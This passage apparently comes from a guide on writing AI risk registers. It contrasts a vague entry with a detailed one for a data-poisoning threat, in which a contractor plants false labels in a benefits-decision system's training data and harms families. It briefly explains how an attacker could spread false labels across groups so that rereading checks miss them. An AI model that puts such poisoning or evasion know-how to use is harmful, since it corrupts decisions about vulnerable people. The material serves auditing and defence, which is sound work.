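The new probability puts the attack in the highest level if the firm uses the upper end of its range. The firm needs the wider test because the new check works best against an attacker who concentrates on one small group. If the attacker instead puts 50 false labels in each group, ten rereadings could easily miss them all in a large group, although each group would also suffer less harm.

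The 2% limit may cause the program to replace correct labels for some unusual families, so a caseworker has to examine the replacements before anyone accuses a contractor.

### A poor entry for the same threat

Many registers would describe this threat in a few words:

| Field | Poor entry | What an auditor cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Data poisoning | Who could do it and how, and so whether the measures fit |
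| Asset | AI system | Whether the firm considered the labels and the contractor's access to them |
| Likelihood and impact | Low; medium | How many people would suffer, over what period, and where the estimate came from |
| Measures | Access control, data validation, human oversight | Whether anyone tested them, against how many false labels, and with what result |
| Residual risk | Low, accepted | Who accepted it and against what limit |
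| Owner | IT department | Who has to act when the counts arrive |
| Review | Regularly | Whether the review is overdue |
| Monitoring | Continuous | Which figure the firm watches, what is normal and what triggers an investigation |

Most of this could be true but unhelpful. The firm had access control, but the contractor logged in with a valid account. Its data validation repaired most of the damaged labels but left enough to harm 33 families. A caseworker signed every refusal, so there was human oversight, but it did not prevent this harm.

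The most serious omission is the test result, because "Low" could mean 30 wrongful refusals or 360. The entry also doesn't describe the test, so an auditor could not repeat it. Without a normal refusal rate for comparison, the firm might not have recognised April's 39% as abnormal.

The longer entry was wrong about the chance of an attack and relied on a weak check of 200 labels. But it gave the size of the sample, when the caseworker drew it and the number of false labels left after repair. An auditor who read it in January could have calculated the 86% and asked for a better check before the administrations installed version 6.
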